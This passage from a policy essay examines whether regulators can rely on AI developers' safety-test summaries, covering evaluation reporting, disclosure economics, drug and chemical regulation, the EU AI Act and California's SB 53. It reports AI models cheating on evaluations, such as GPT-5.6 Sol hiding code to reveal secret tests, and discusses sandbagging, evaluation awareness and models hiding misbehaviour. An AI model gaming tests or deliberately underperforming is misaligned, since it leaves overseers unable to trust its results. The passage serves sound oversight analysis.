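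The choice of requests also affects the average, sometimes to the developer's disadvantage. OpenAI builds its main tests for disallowed content from deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.5, it also estimated the rates on a more typical sample of conversations. OpenAI traced one poor score in the main tests to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A reader who saw only the scores would have judged the model too harshly.

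The format of the questions can hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires them to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

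An official reading OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. The easier version of the test had probably reached its limit and could no longer distinguish the two models. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after the o3 report, so the choice looks honest, even though it concealed an improvement.

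Anthropic made a similar point about its own field in November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warned that results can depend on the order of the answer options and on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open. Anthropic also criticized refusal rates as a measure of safety, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well while giving no help to a person in crisis.

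### From a score to "safe"

A score can be accurate, well elicited and fully described, and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation. On the others, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

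The hacking results had the same gap. OpenAI concluded that its models did not solve professional-level exercises often enough to be dangerous, but it didn't say how often would be enough. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them without internet access. Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4's performance on three simulated networks was "generally higher" than that of an earlier model, which had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, but DeepMind didn't publish its thresholds either.

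Accurate test scores are harder to interpret when a summary leaves out relevant comparisons. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind charted the model's chemistry and biology scores against those of earlier Gemini models, showing modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of them, the experts had taken a harder version, which favors the model in the comparison.

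Stein-Perlman's post is one critic's reading, without a fixed scoring method. Reed and colleagues were more systematic. They used a published reporting checklist to mark each chemical or biological test in the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers marked independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They then sent their marks to the companies for comment.

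Together, the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria at least once, but individual tests did much worse. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of its 19 applicable criteria, even partly, and none in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

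The last of these supports Stein-Perlman's complaint, though Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies. They accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of setting a pass mark in advance, and suggest publishing indicative results that would signal a higher risk. Their sample was small, and reports may have improved since. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It also praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, so Stein-Perlman's criticism of elicitation may no longer apply to those tests.

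### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long software tasks, and got three results that differed by a factor of more than 20. METR reports this ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

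GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

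| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. The two larger estimates therefore describe tasks far longer than any the model attempted. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

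OpenAI could easily have reported a single number, and it would have been hard to fault. Reporting 11.3 hours would have followed METR's standard method, and readers would have placed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. If OpenAI had reported 270 hours, readers would have imagined a system that could do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. They would not have learned from either number that the model cheated at a record rate. An official worried about losing control of AI systems might care more about that than about the model's skill at software.

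Even a summary of METR's conclusion could mislead. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, because its own time-horizon measurement had failed. A reader who saw only the conclusion would assume that the time-horizon test had established it.

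OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

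Cheating often makes much less difference to a score. Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web research test, and found 11 cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic closed the loopholes and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The effect depends heavily on the model. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, described in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An official comparing two companies' scores would need to know how each company had treated cheating.

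### When the model recognizes the test

Even a developer that reports everything it knows can be wrong if its model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with real users, or it might "sandbag", which means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release.

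Suppose that the model in the invented biology test could solve 60 of the 150 tasks, but it recognizes the test and deliberately fails 50 of those 60. The graders correctly mark those 50 answers wrong, along with the 90 that were beyond the model's ability, and the developer reports that the model solved ten tasks. The graders and the developer have all acted honestly. An official who read all the transcripts would probably also conclude, falsely, that the model could solve only ten tasks, because the information was lost when the model gave its wrong answers, before anyone graded or reported them.

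Developers look for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, explains that the company doesn't expect a model to reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning every time, but considers it unlikely that the model would never do so. Mowshowitz doubts that this will hold for more capable models. The check is useful because it would probably catch a model that sandbagged often and carelessly, but it offers much less assurance about a model that has learned not to mention sandbagging in its reasoning.

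A summary that truthfully reports a fall in observed misbehaviour could be describing a safer model or one that hides its misbehaviour better. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR would become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them.

### Wider reviews of published documents

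Most broad studies measure how much companies disclose, which is easier than measuring whether their summaries are fair. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Scores on the index may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. A clearer sign of declining openness is that only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74 per cent the year before. But the index covers many subjects besides safety, including training data and copyright, so a company could score poorly and still describe its biology tests fairly.

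Inconsistent layouts make omissions harder to spot. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation for five frontier models and 100 other model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. An official who doesn't find a heading can't easily tell whether the developer left the subject out or covered it elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that complete documentation can also mislead, because developers may present it as proof of rigorous testing.

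The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked more directly at fairness, comparing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* singles out a test by the UK's AI safety institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at blocking hidden malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm.

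Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but the reviewers thought it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some other areas. Their criticism is about emphasis, on which reasonable readers can differ. The figure of "seven times" itself omits the underlying rates, so it could describe a rise from 1 to 7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent.

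### Deliberate, careless and honest omissions

A developer may leave a result out of a summary because it looks bad. It may also do so by accident, as when an editor cuts a caveat or a tester forgets to pass on a file. Or the writer, who has to make the summary shorter than the record, may in good faith leave out a result that seems unimportant.

Companies can omit a figure for different reasons and still publish the same text. Take the sentence "The model completed the task on 20 per cent of attempts." One company might have calculated the figure for ten attempts, disliked it and deleted it. Another might have been in a hurry and not thought to calculate it. A third might have reported single attempts because its competitors did, so that readers could compare the models. It is just as hard for outsiders to tell why Anthropic gave no warning about LAB-Bench.

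Carelessness is common enough to be a serious possibility. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the wrong model's name on several figures and the wrong effort setting for one result. The company fixed these errors two days after publication. Anthropic also corrected wrong coding-test numbers for Claude Opus 4 after it had already published the right ones in a document about a later model.

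A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview bore more directly on safety. After three days, the company clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Someone who had read only the original could have thought the whole system had been tested. Outsiders know about such changes because Anthropic lists them at the front of its documents. A developer that corrected its mistakes silently, or never noticed them, would appear more careful.

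Outside testers guard against the same problem. SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the company's report where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers see its findings in context. This protects the tester whether the company's summary is dishonest, careless or just short.

A run of omissions that all favour the developer is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it looks, because honest writers can leave out the same things. Someone who believes that a model is safe will tend to regard caveats as clutter. Companies also have more reason to investigate a bad score than a good one. OpenAI examined GPT-5.5's poor result and found the harmless translation requests. If a flaw in a test had made the model look safer than it was, fewer people would have had a reason to look for it. To tell deliberate omissions from honest ones, an official would need evidence from outside the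 summary, such as earlier drafts, the dates of the test runs and the messages between the people who ran the tests and the people who wrote about them.

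## When a regulator can rely on the summary alone

An official who has only a summary must decide how to interpret the results it leaves out. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modelling a company that knows its own value and investors who don't. They found that a sceptical reader can sometimes learn the whole truth from a self-interested author without requiring disclosure. This holds only if the reader knows what the author could disclose, and AI regulators often don't know which tests a developer has run.

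### The unravelling argument

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, which scores models from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), and every score is equally likely. A developer can publish its score or say nothing. It can't publish a false score, because the regulator can check it against the record. The regulator treats each developer according to the score it expects that developer's model to have, so every developer wants the regulator to expect as high a score as possible.

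If only developers with scores above 50 publish at first, the rest average 25, and a sensible regulator treats each of them as a 25. Developers with scores above 25 then lose by staying silent, so they publish too. The average of those still silent falls to 12.5, so those above 12.5 publish next. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

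Smith's proof, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, starts with the value T that a reader attaches to silence. Everyone with a score above T publishes, so only those with scores below T stay silent, and T must equal their average score. But that average is always less than T, so no value above the bottom of the range works.

Disclosures still need checking. Smith's model assumes that they are truthful, perhaps because an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps them so. If the regulator can trust the figures it receives, it can draw conclusions about the ones that are missing.

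The regulator also has to act on its suspicions when a developer leaves out a result. If officials treat a missing result as neutral, every developer with a below-average score has a reason to omit it. A regulator that begins by presuming compliance, as the AI Office does with developers that follow the Code, puts less pressure on them to disclose, and unravelling depends on that pressure.

### When silence might be innocent

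In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails if a silent party might have nothing to disclose. Suppose some developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. A developer with a bad score can then keep quiet and hope to pass for one of them. The regulator can't treat all silent developers as the worst, because some of their models are ordinary.

The point at which developers stop publishing can be worked out exactly for the scores from 0 to 100. Let p be the chance that a developer has no result, and let T again be the score below which developers with a result withhold it. The silent developers then fall into two groups:

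- A share p of all developers has no result. Their models would score 50 on average.
- A share (1 − p) × T/100 has a result below T and is hiding it. Their models score T/2 on average.

The regulator can't tell the groups apart, so it values every silent developer at the combined average:

value of silence = [50p + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

A developer whose score is exactly T gains nothing either way, so the value of silence must equal T. Substituting T on the left and clearing the fraction gives

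(1 − p)T² + 200pT − 10,000p = 0

and the positive solution simplifies to

T = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p)

If the probability that a developer has a result is 0.8, then p is 0.2 and T is about 31. Among 1,000 developers, 200 have no result and about 247 are hiding a score below 31. The average for all 447 is (200 × 50 + 247 × 15.5) ÷ 447, or about 31, which matches T.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Scores it withholds | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
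|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below about 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | Below about 31 | 45% | 55% |
| 99% | Below about 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | None | None | Does not arise |

As testing becomes more common, developers withhold fewer scores, and a missing score becomes stronger evidence of a bad one. The improvement is slow, however, because T depends on the square root of p. Even if 99 per cent of developers have run the test, those with scores below 9, whose models are the most dangerous, can still withhold their scores and pass for one of the few that haven't run it.

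#### What this implies for mandatory testing

A duty to test removes the innocent explanation for a missing score, which is that the developer never ran the test. Once the regulator knows that every developer has a score, the original argument applies again, and the regulator can infer that a developer withholding its score has a bad one. The regulator has to know that developers have obeyed the duty, because even a small doubt makes the innocent explanation somewhat plausible again.

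A duty to publish works less well without a duty to test. Suppose that developers must publish any result they have but needn't run the test. If they all obey, the regulator can infer from silence only that a developer didn't test, so it values that developer's model at 50. A developer that tests also expects a valuation of 50 but has to pay for the test, so it would do better not to test.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and to summarize, in a transparency report, the assessments it made under that framework. The law therefore creates a duty to test, but the developer decides what the duty covers. An official can compare the framework with the report and ask about any promised test that is missing. This comparison reveals little if the framework promises only to "assess biological risk" without naming specific tests.

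A useful testing duty therefore specifies the test, the model version, the settings and the date. In the invented biology test, a developer could satisfy a general duty to test for biological risk by running only one of the four configurations, and the regulator wouldn't know whether results existed for the other three.

The difficulty grows with the number of tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a model by Hyun Song Shin in which a report's author holds many pieces of evidence and can reveal any subset of them. Unravelling fails there too, because the reader doesn't know how many pieces there are. A developer that reports 15 favourable tests might have run 15 or 20. If it ran 20 and the regulator requires a complete list, signed by someone with authority, the developer has to list the other five or make a false statement.

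### Costs, old results and weak enforcement

Developers may also withhold results because publishing them is expensive. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the theory in the early 1980s. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of c points, it publishes only when its score is at least c points above the score the regulator would infer from silence. Let T be the lowest score that developers publish. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the withheld scores average T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. A cost worth 10 points therefore leads developers to withhold every score below 20, even if the regulator knows that all of them have tested.

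If the regulator accepts trade secrecy as a reason for silence, a developer with a score of 5 can give the same reason as one with a score of 18. Reducing the cost of disclosure works better than guessing which of them is sincere. An inspection at the developer's offices that reduced this cost from 10 points to 2 would lower the disclosure threshold from 20 to 4.

The age of a result can also be hidden information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a writer who has an accurate observation of something that keeps changing, and a reader who doesn't know how old the observation is. If proving the date costs anything, writers prove it when their observations are fresh but not when they are sufficiently stale. A safety score is stale in this sense if the model has since acquired new tools and filters. An official therefore has some reason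 to assume that an undated test is old.

A legal duty to disclose affects what companies report but doesn't guarantee that they comply. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of obeying, even when they face penalties if caught. Franke and Simons (2023) modelled a rule that applies only to companies whose value falls below a set line, with uncertain enforcement. In their model, low-value companies disclosed because the rule required it, high-value companies disclosed voluntarily, and those in the middle did not disclose. A rule that required AI developers to report only clearly dangerous results could have the same effect, and the regulator would hear least about near misses.

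These models leave out a good deal. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts, and suggests that they do so to protect their reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits over delay. AI developers publish unflattering results too, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. The thresholds of 31 and 41 therefore poorly predict what any actual company will do. The theory is more useful for comparing legal rules, because it identifies what knowledge lets a regulator interpret a company's silence.

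### Drugs: a summary with the data attached

For most new drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives detailed data on individual patients, and its statisticians often rerun the company's analyses. Section 3031 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, created a lighter procedure called summary level review. It allows the FDA to approve a new use of a drug based on a "qualified data summary", meaning a summary of clinical data that demonstrates that the drug is safe and effective for that use.

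The statute attaches several conditions:

1. The drug is already on the market, and the company is applying to add a use.
2. The FDA already has acceptable data showing that the drug is safe.
3. The FDA has decided that this particular use is suitable for summary level review.
4. The company submits all the data it used to develop the summary.

Under the fourth condition, the company discloses as much as before, but the FDA reads less of it. A reviewer who finds something odd can open the data the same day. The company can't predict which tables the reviewer will open, so it has a reason to make all of them match the summary. The FDA must also publish each year how many applications it reviewed this way and for how many of those it also used the full data, so outsiders can see how heavily it relies on summaries.

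The condition covers the data behind the summary, so it wouldn't by itself expose a trial that the company left out. But under other rules, a company that wants to test a drug on people in the United States to support a new use generally has to file its plan with the FDA before the trial begins. The agency then knows that the trial exists and can ask what happened to it, which brings p in Dye's model close to zero.

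AI regulators have no equivalent of the filed trial plan. The condition about existing safety data is also harder to apply to AI. A drug with a new use is still the same molecule, while a new version of an AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The closest counterpart would be a small change, such as an extra language or a new price tier, to a model whose full record the regulator had already examined. Developers would have to show that the change was small.

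### Chemicals: a summary with occasional inspections

European chemicals law covers far more products and relies much more on summaries. Under the REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Annexes to the regulation list the studies the company needs, and the list gets longer as the tonnage rises. For the important studies, the company files a "robust study summary", which should be detailed enough for a reader to assess the study largely without the full report.

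ECHA checks registrations in two stages. The first is a completeness check, which normally takes no more than three weeks. The agency confirms that the company has supplied something under each required heading, but REACH expressly excludes any assessment of the data's quality or adequacy at this stage. If the registration is complete, the company gets a registration number and can sell the substance.

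The second is a compliance check, in which ECHA's scientists examine whether the information meets the legal requirements. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of registrations in each tonnage band. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20 per cent, with deadlines in 2023 and 2027 depending on the tonnage. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked more than 15,000 registrations, or about a fifth of those that require a full set of data.

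In 2018 ECHA completed 286 compliance checks and found important safety information missing in 211 of them, or 74 per cent. All of these registrations had already passed the completeness check. Companies can fill in a section by arguing that a study is unnecessary, for instance because test results for a similar chemical already exist. ECHA has often rejected such arguments once its scientists read them.

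The 74 per cent figure doesn't describe all registrations. ECHA mostly picks substances it already has reason to worry about, so its sample probably contains more bad files than a random one. Missing information also doesn't show that a substance is dangerous or that the company hid anything. But the figure is strong evidence that passing a completeness check is a poor indicator of quality. An AI regulator that only confirmed that a transparency report had text under every heading would learn about as much as ECHA learns from its completeness check in the first three weeks.

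REACH has an advantage over the AI laws. Its annexes list the required studies, so officials can see when a company has left one out without giving a reason. Companies must also keep the information behind their registrations for at least ten years after they last make or supply the substance, and hand it over on request.

### How the AI Office can go behind a summary

The EU's AI Act lets officials check a Model Report by asking for information under Article 91 or testing the model under Article 92.

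According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires, or for "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the developer is complying. That wording seems broad enough to cover raw transcripts, abandoned test runs and internal analyses, provided that officials can explain why they need them. The procedure runs as follows:

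1. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. This step is optional.
2. The Commission sends a request that states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information, sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. The developer must supply the information. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the developer remains responsible for it.

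The scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request. The panel must give proper reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work.

The warning about incomplete answers makes a reply to a request more reliable than an ordinary summary, but the reply only has to cover the question asked. If officials ask for the results of the biology test in the Model Report, the developer can answer fully without mentioning a second biology test. Omitting the second test would make the answer incomplete if officials had asked for a list of every biology test the developer ran on any version of the model, including unfinished ones.

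A regulator reading a developer's documents can't find what the developer never looked for. The European Commission's *Article 92* therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Office can do this to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

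The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It may request access through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or through other technical means, including the source code. As with requests for documents, the Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn of fines. The AI Office may also begin with a dialogue, in this case about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. The Commission must set out the detailed arrangements in separate implementing acts.

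Lawfare describes the Act's enforcement powers as steps that officials are meant to take in order. Mondaq gives a similar account, in which the AI Office moves from requests to its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate, and reports that the office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Article 92 is a little more flexible, because only the compliance ground depends on earlier, inadequate answers. If the scientific panel raises an alarm about a model, officials can ask for access without first exchanging documents for months.

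API access may still not give testers what they need, because the ordinary interface has the developer's safeguards switched on. Officials could use the phrase "further appropriate technical means" to request a version without safety training. How much access they get may depend on the implementing acts and on how well they argue their case.

### How California can go behind a summary

SB 53 contains no comparable procedure. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the tests behind a summary or to examine a model. It also does not specify how the Attorney General should gather evidence before suing.

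An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as a model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access to it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would also have had to keep the results of their assessments and hire an outside auditor. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

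The Attorney General does have general powers that California gives its department heads. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 761*, a department head may investigate matters under the department's jurisdiction and violations of the laws it administers. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11181* allows the department head, among other powers, to inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and testimony, and send written questions. If a company refuses, *Government Code section 11187* allows the department head to ask a court to order it to comply.

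The leading case is *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1961. The Attorney General was investigating possible violations of competition law involving concrete blocks and had demanded 15 months of documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite. The company ignored the demand and the court orders that followed. A lower court fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents.

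The Supreme Court confirmed that the Attorney General could demand documents without filing charges or opening a formal hearing. It said, borrowing from an earlier federal decision, that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be reasonably definite, seek relevant information and concern a matter the agency may investigate. A company can't refuse by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. The court still annulled the contempt order, because the papers served on Rocklite lacked a notice that state law required.

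*Brovelli* was decided more than sixty years before SB 53, so applying it to AI summaries is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The Attorney General enforces SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements. Whether a summary is misleading depends on the tests behind it, so the Attorney General's demand for those tests should count as relevant. It is less clear that the Office of Emergency Services could make the same demand, because the law gives it no role in enforcement.

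California's powers are therefore stronger than those in SB 53 alone, but they suit an investigation better than routine supervision. The officials who receive the confidential summaries would have to persuade a different office to open a case. SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to keep their unredacted test records, so the records might be gone by then. The state can use subpoenas to obtain documents and make employees testify, but nothing in these provisions clearly entitles it to run new tests on a model, which the AI Office can do under Article 92.

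### The argument over "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, based its principles on "trust but verify". Supporters and critics of SB 53 both cite the report but disagree about whether the law includes verification.

The case for SB 53 is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. In the meantime, SB 53 produces evidence that can help the government decide what to require later. Carnegie considers the law a first step and says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

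The Carnegie report defends an approach that some of its writers have a stake in. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California Report and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. They know the law unusually well, but readers who want a detached assessment of it will also need other sources.

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the company said that the bill implements "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements, and contrasted these with the technical mandates of SB 1047. On this view, publishing a summary is a form of verification because journalists, researchers and competitors can criticize it. Such criticism can expose weak reasoning, as Stein-Perlman's critique showed, but it can't address a test that nobody outside the company has heard of. The public also never sees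 the summaries about internal use.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 has no verification mechanism. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it says enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions, and will probably reach only egregious cases. It quotes the California Report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. The report cites the tobacco industry as its example of companies that distorted public understanding of a danger despite the available evidence.

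ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could honestly state in its summary that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Verifying the summary would confirm that it was true but would not reduce the risk.

ARI is right that nobody has to check the summaries routinely, but it slightly overstates how much the law depends on suspicion. Under *Brovelli*, the Attorney General may ask for records simply to confirm that a company is obeying the law, though an office with many other duties will rarely do that without a tip. ARI's disagreement with Carnegie is partly about timing, because Carnegie also wants a stronger system of verification and expects SB 53 to help California build it. If one of the undisclosed results concerns a serious danger, the regulator may not learn of it while that system is being built.

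### Developers' objections to fuller disclosure

Developers and their trade associations have three main reasons for preferring short summaries: secrecy, security and cost.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a set of industry comments on the Code of Practice, says that detailed accounts of a model's architecture, or of each stage of its training, could expose trade secrets. It also warns that readers may misinterpret some figures, because companies have no standard way of measuring them. The warning is fair, but it is a reason for companies to explain how they measured a figure rather than leave it out, because a regulator that never sees the figure can't ask about the method.

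The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected on security grounds even to SB 53's confidential summaries. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they argued that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. Theft of full transcripts would be worse, but officials could read the transcripts on the developer's premises and leave with only notes on whether the summary was accurate.

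Reporting takes staff time as well as money. The comments on the Code say that a report every six months would take engineers away from safety research to produce redundant documents. They propose that developers update their reports only after a major shift in a model's risks. This would save work, but it would bring back Dye's problem. The developer would decide whether such a shift had occurred, so an official who received no update couldn't tell whether the model's risks were stable or the developer had missed or played down new ones.

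The comments are more persuasive about outside testers. The draft would have had developers give evaluators time, engineering help, computing power and "non-restrictive" access. The industry wanted to limit access to selected assessors under strict rules, and suggested supplementing it with outside research and rewards for people who report flaws. Strict confidentiality rules are compatible with a thorough test, but rules that let the developer choose the assessor or the questions are much less so.

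None of these objections applies strongly to keeping records. A developer that stores its transcripts securely gives away no secrets and spends little, since it already has them. Yet a regulator's ability to ask for the records later makes it risky to write a misleading summary now. A general duty to keep the underlying records would therefore be one of the cheapest improvements to SB 53.

### Conditions for reasonable reliance

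The theory and the experience of regulating drugs and chemicals suggest that officials can reasonably rely on the summary alone only if they know which tests the developer ran, or at least which tests it was obliged to run. The underlying record must also still exist, and someone must have the power to demand it. Developers must expect officials to use that power sometimes and to count an unexplained gap against them.

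| Regime | Does the regulator know which tests exist? | Can it get the underlying record? | Are there routine checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA summary level review | Usually, from trial plans filed in advance | It already has the data | The FDA can open the data in any case |
| REACH | It knows which studies the law requires | Yes, on request | Yes, at least 20% of registrations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Only in part, because developers choose many of their tests | Yes, on request, with access to the model if necessary | No fixed share |
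| California SB 53 | It knows only what the developer's framework promises | Probably, if the Attorney General issues a subpoena and the record still exists | No |

The stakes also matter. Checking a summary is worthwhile if the expected benefit outweighs the time and money it takes. The expected benefit is the chance that the summary hides something important, multiplied by the chance that a check would find it and by the harm that finding it would prevent.

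Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious omission from a summary at 5 per cent, and a day spent reading a sample of transcripts would uncover it half the time. Such a day would then uncover a serious omission one time in 40. If each discovery prevented $100,000 of harm on average, the day would be worth $2,500, and a busy office might reasonably skip it. But SB 53 addresses harms of more than $1 billion. Even if only one serious omission in a thousand would have led to a disaster that large, the day would be worth $25,000, far more than an official's daily pay.

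The same calculation shows when reading more documents is a waste of time. If the official mainly worries that the model deliberately failed the test, the transcripts will probably look normal, so the chance of finding the problem in them is close to zero. The official would do better to ask for access to the model.

A regulator could sensibly accept a summary alone for a minor update to a model whose full record it had recently examined, particularly if the developer could withdraw the update within hours. Relying on a summary is much harder to justify for a new frontier model, because its abilities are uncertain and nobody can recall its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the developer releases them. California's officials will often have to accept the summary anyway, because SB 53 gives them no practical way to check it before release.

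## What a complete summary must contain

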